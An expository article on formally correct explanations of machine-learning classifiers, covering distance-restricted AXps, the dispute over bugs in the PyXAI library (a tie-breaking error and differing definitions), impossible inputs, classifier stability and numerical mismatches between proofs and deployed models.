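Proofs and certificates do not help when no program can compute the explanation. This is still usually true of plain AXps for large neural networks, where Marques-Silva sees no improvement since 2019. Monotonic networks are an exception because findAXp only has to run them.

Researchers have made more progress by weakening the guarantee. A distance-restricted AXp guarantees the prediction only for inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance:

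∀x ∈ 𝔽 : (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v)

The earlier student, with Q = 10, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 0, illustrates the difference when each mark can change by at most one point. If the exam mark stays at 10, lowering the quiz mark to 9 and the homework mark to 4 still gives a score of 9.1 and an A. Lowering the exam mark to 9 as well gives 8.5 and a B. The distance-restricted AXp is therefore {X}, whereas the plain AXp is {Q, X}. The shorter explanation holds only for small changes, since a quiz mark of 0 would lower the grade below an A.

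For a neural network, testing whether a set of features meets this weaker condition means checking whether a small change to the other features can alter the prediction. Adversarial robustness tools already perform such checks, and Marques-Silva reports that they have made explanations of complex networks significantly more scalable. To certify such an explainer, someone would have to verify the robustness tool or obtain certificates from it, as with a SAT solver.

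Writing the proofs may soon take less human work. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from Axiom, reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a proof of about 43.1 million lines in the proof assistant Lean in 24 days. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem used the AI model Claude to write Rocq-checked proofs that code in 123 open-source libraries does not crash, under stated assumptions. These results suggest that agents could also make explainers much easier to certify, but proving an explainer correct does not make its explanations any faster to compute.

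## The PyXAI dispute and the limits of a correctness proof

The best-documented errors in a formal explainer are those in PyXAI, a Python library for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its developers work at CRIL, a computer science laboratory at the University of Artois in France. On PyXAI's website they promise that its explanations, unlike those of LIME and SHAP, are correct, meaning that they reflect the exact behaviour of the model. In November 2025 Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* that PyXAI's explanations often failed to meet the definitions of an AXp and a CXp.

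### Testing an explainer from outside

Huang and colleagues checked PyXAI's answers against the definitions and sorted the failures into two groups. Some answers were false, because the features in a supposed AXp did not guarantee the prediction, or changing those in a supposed CXp could not alter it. Others were redundant, because they met the relevant condition but included a feature that could be left out.

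For a random forest, a solver can run such a test without information about how the explainer works. It first searches for a counterexample to the whole explanation, then searches again with each feature freed in turn. The test is practical for forests of realistic size. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) computed a whole AXp in less than a second on average for 28 of 31 data sets, using forests of 100 trees.

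Ignatiev and Izza maintain rival explainers, XReason and RFxpl, so they have a stake in the result. This matters little for a false AXp, since anyone can run the forest on the counterexample and see that the class differs. Whether an explanation is redundant depends more on the definition, and most of the dispute is about that.

### The tie-breaking bug

In a reply titled *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers confirm that the library handled ties in two-class random forests incorrectly, which produced false explanations in some cases. Ties can occur when a forest has an even number of trees, and the model then needs a rule for choosing the class. The developers have since fixed the bug.

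A forest of two trees can show how a mistake about ties leads to a false explanation. Suppose the first tree votes yes if x₁ = 1, the second votes yes if x₂ = 1, and a tie counts as no. The instance (1, 1) is classified as yes, and its only AXp contains both features, because changing either one produces a tie. Suppose the explainer looks for counterexamples only among inputs where more than half of the trees vote no. There are none with x₁ fixed at 1, because the first tree always votes yes. The explainer therefore returns x₁ alone, although (1, 0) also has x₁ = 1 and is classified as no.

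Such slips are easy to make. *PyXAI*, a set of slides from April 2026 by Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, encodes both a yes and a no as more than half of the votes. This is right for the three trees in their example, but with an even number of trees, a tie counts as neither. The formula in the critics' own paper fails when the number of trees is odd instead. To check the fairness and robustness of two-class forests with M trees, Izza and colleagues require at least ⌊M/2⌋ votes for one class and at least ⌊M/2⌋ + 1 for the other in the printed formula. This is right for the 100 trees in their experiments, but with three trees it lets one class win with a single vote.

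Nobody could complete a Coq proof that either formula is correct for every number of trees. A correctness proof for a SAT-based explainer must show that every input with a different class satisfies the formula given to the solver, and in the two-tree example the input (1, 0) does not. The tie-breaking bug is therefore good evidence that explainers of this kind should be certified.

The developers say the false explanations do not look very frequent in the study's results and would probably be rarer with more trees. This is plausible, since the bug matters only if the worst case the explanation allows is an exact tie, which cannot occur with an odd number of trees.

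### Feature values or conditions

The developers describe the other discrepancies as numerous and attribute most of them to a difference in definitions. An AXp fixes features at their values in the instance, while PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "age over 5".

Their example is a model that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. It uses the patient's age A and a feature B, which is 1 if the patient has received a particular vaccine, and says yes if

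(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and B = 0).

An unvaccinated patient aged 25 is the instance (25, 0) and gets a yes. Fixing A at 25 guarantees a yes, because the first alternative then holds whatever B is. Fixing only B at 0 does not, since an unvaccinated child of 3 gets a no. So {A} is the only AXp.

If the explanation has to consist of conditions from the model, there are two minimal ones:

| Explanation | Patients it covers | Features it uses |
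|---|---|---|
| A = 25 (the AXp) | everyone aged 25 | A |
| A > 5 and A ≤ 30 | everyone over 5 and up to 30 | A |
| A > 5 and B = 0 | everyone over 5 without the vaccine | A and B |

By the AXp definition, the explanation in the last row is redundant, because it uses both features when {A} is enough. But neither of its conditions can be removed. Without B = 0, for example, it would cover a vaccinated 40-year-old, who gets a no.

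The developers argue that conditions are more useful for finding faults in a model. A doctor who reads "the patient is 25" may see nothing wrong, but can see from "the patient is over 5 and at most 30" that the model would give the medication to children, and may know that it should not.

Their case is even stronger for contrastive explanations. The only CXp is {A}, which does not tell anyone that changing the age to 26 would make no difference. In fact, if B stays at 0, the answer changes only at age 5 or below, which is no help to a 25-year-old. In terms of conditions there is another possibility, which is to be over 30 and vaccinated. The developers prefer it because a patient can wait and get the vaccine. (They put the wait at five years, but a patient of exactly 30 still gets a yes.)

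Marques-Silva and his co-authors do not deny that such explanations are useful. In his 2026 overview, Marques-Silva says that the equalities in an AXp can be generalised to other relations. He also co-wrote *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) with Izza, Ignatiev and two others. The developers cite the conference version in their defence.

### What the difference in definitions can explain

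The difference in definitions can explain the redundant AXps, but not the false ones. If a set of conditions guarantees the prediction, the features in those conditions also guarantee it when they keep their values from the instance, because all the conditions then hold. An explanation that is correct by PyXAI's definition therefore cannot be a false AXp, though it may be a redundant one. The false AXps are errors by either definition, which the developers accept by tracing them to the tie-breaking bug.

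PyXAI also offers some explanations that are redundant by design. A "majoritary reason" guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, with each tree considered separately, which makes it quick to compute. Audemard and colleagues give an example with three trees in which x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 1 guarantee the forest's decision. Two of the trees can change their votes, but never both on the same input. The majoritary reason also includes x₃ = 1, to secure the vote of one of these two trees. According to the slides, majoritary reasons may contain irrelevant features, so testing them as if they were AXps would be a mistake.

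The developers defend the false contrastive explanations differently. They say that the study's examples do not arise if PyXAI uses its domain theory, a set of facts about how the conditions are related. For instance, anyone over 30 is also over 5. In the study's random-forest example, PyXAI had supposedly returned a condition on feature 1. With the domain theory, it returns one on feature 7, which the developers say is correct. They give the same answer for boosted trees. According to Izza and colleagues, the scripts that compute contrastive explanations for boosted trees come from the supplement to a 2023 paper.

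A rule that approves anyone who is over 5 or not over 30 approves everybody. Without the domain theory, a solver treats the two conditions as unrelated and can make both fail at once by combining "not over 5" with "over 30". The explainer would then report that a different age could change the decision, although no such age exists. For AXps, omitting the domain theory can only add redundant features, because a guarantee that also covers impossible inputs still covers the possible ones.

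The defence is sound if the domain theory is always on. If users can leave it off without a warning, they may still get false explanations, whoever is to blame. A certified explainer could require the domain theory as an input, and its proof would then have to show that every reported change is possible.

Izza and colleagues repeated the criticism in March 2026 and left PyXAI out of their experiments because of it. Their discussion of PyXAI does not mention the developers' reply, which is undated, so the developers' point about definitions has no public answer. The point is a good one, because nobody can judge an algorithm's correctness against a specification it was not written to meet. This applies to proofs as much as to tests. If the developers had proved PyXAI correct in Coq by their own definition, they would have had to fix the tie-breaking rule to finish the proof, but a test for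 AXps would still have counted "A > 5 and B = 0" as a failure. A user who wanted the shortest list of features would also have had reason to complain.

### Impossible inputs

The specification also has to settle which inputs count, since an AXp may include a feature only to rule out an impossible input.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job and has held it for at least two years. It approves an applicant who has held a job for five years. When findAXp frees the job feature, its lower point is an applicant who has no job but has held it for five years. The model rejects this impossible applicant, so findAXp keeps both features. If the specification excluded such applicants, the five years alone would guarantee approval, and the job feature would be redundant.

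When some combinations are impossible, a proof that covers all of them therefore still shows that an explanation guarantees the prediction, but no longer that the explanation is minimal. Excluding impossible inputs gives shorter explanations, but such an input may occur anyway. If a clerk forgot to clear the years field for an applicant who had lost a job, the bank would refuse the applicant, even though the five years on record were supposed to guarantee approval. The PyXAI developers point out that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva have themselves worked on using background knowledge in explanations.

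### When the classifier is not stable

Hurault and Marques-Silva's proof also assumes that the classifier is monotonic or at least stable. A model with a single feature from 0 to 10 might predict class 1 from 3 to 7 and class 0 elsewhere. Models that recognise a normal range, such as a healthy body temperature, behave like this.

The model predicts class 1 for the instance 5. findAXp finds class 0 at both 0 and 10, so it frees the feature and returns the empty set. An empty AXp would mean that the model predicts class 1 for every input, but it predicts class 0 at 0 and 10. The correct AXp contains the feature.

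The Coq theorem is still true, because it covers only classifiers that meet the condition. But extraction drops the condition, so the OCaml code accepts any classifier.

The medication example has the same problem. Among vaccinated patients, the model outputs yes only for those over 5 and up to 30. For a vaccinated patient of 25, findAXp would return the empty set whichever feature it tried first. For the unvaccinated patient in the developers' example, findAXp returns the correct answer, {A}, if it tries age first, but the empty set if it tries the vaccine first.

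A programmer could catch some of these errors with simple checks. Checking that the two classes are equal to the prediction as well as to each other would expose the mistake for the instance 5, but not for the instance 1, whose class is also 0. An empty explanation is also a warning, since a stable classifier produces one only if it is constant. In a model with more features, however, the same error can leave a non-empty set that looks normal.

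A better solution is to verify stability before anyone uses the explainer. Antoine Miné gave talks on this at ForML meetings, one in March 2025 on abstract interpretation and a later one on decision tree models. Abstract interpretation analyses programs by computing with ranges of values and overestimating what can happen. If the overestimate contains no violation, the classifier is stable, but any violation it does contain may be real or may come from the overestimate.

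For a single decision tree, the check can be exact. One method, which may not be Miné's, uses the fact that each leaf covers a box of inputs, with a range for every feature. The tree is unstable exactly when there are three boxes P, Q and R such that P and R have the same class, Q has a different one, and some points p in P, q in Q and r in R satisfy p ≤ q ≤ r. A program can test the last condition one feature at a time, using only the ends of the ranges. A tree with 100 leaves has at most a million triples of boxes, which a computer can check quickly. In the one-feature example, the boxes below 3, from 3 to 7 and above 7 make the tree unstable.

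A forest is harder to check because the boxes of its trees overlap and divide the inputs into far more regions. The check also requires access to the model's internals, which findAXp does not need. But each model needs to be checked only once, and findAXp can still treat it as a black box afterward.

### Code and numbers

Even with the right definition and a stable classifier, the program that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Users have to trust Coq, its extraction mechanism, the OCaml compiler and the code that connects the explainer to the model. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, warn that verification tools are very hard to get right and need rigorous testing. They are writing about Alive2, which checks compiler optimisations, whereas Coq has a small core that checks every proof. The connecting code is probably a weaker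 point than Coq, because people write it separately for each model and the proof does not cover it.

The model in the proof may also calculate differently from the one in use. In the grading example, a student with 0 in the quiz, 3 in the exam, 2 in the homework and no project scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, just enough for an E. In double-precision arithmetic, which rounds each step, the result is 1.9999999999999998, and the grade is an F. A certified explainer that used exact fractions would then explain why the student got an E, although the grade the student received was an F.

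findAXp can avoid this by calling the deployed model itself. Rounding does not make the grading rule any less monotonic, since it never reverses the order of two numbers. An explainer that relies on a SAT solver has to work from a formula that describes the model, and there the description can be wrong in larger ways than rounding.

In the original random forest method, for example, each tree votes for a class, but Izza and colleagues note that the popular library scikit-learn combines the trees' probability estimates instead. Suppose three trees assign yes probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The majority vote is yes, but the average is about 0.43, so scikit-learn would predict no. Izza and colleagues changed scikit-learn's code to use majority voting in their experiments. Someone who applied the same explainer to an unmodified forest could get a correct explanation of a different model, even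 if the explainer had been proved correct in Coq.

### Finding bugs and proving their absence

Outside tests can catch such mismatches, provided the tester runs the deployed model rather than the explainer's description of it. Such tests also work on uncertified explainers, and nearly all explainers are uncertified. In an invited talk at the SAT 2026 conference, Marques-Silva said that the formal guarantees of logic-based explanation matter only if people can check the implemented explainers for bugs. He mentioned the work on certification but said it was more important to have shown that publicly available explainers can contain bugs.

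He co-authored both the 2023 proof and the PyXAI study, so this verdict on certification does not come from a rival. It is also a reasonable ranking of the results so far, because the proof produced one new explainer for stable classifiers, whereas the tests found a bug in a library that people were already using, and its developers fixed it.
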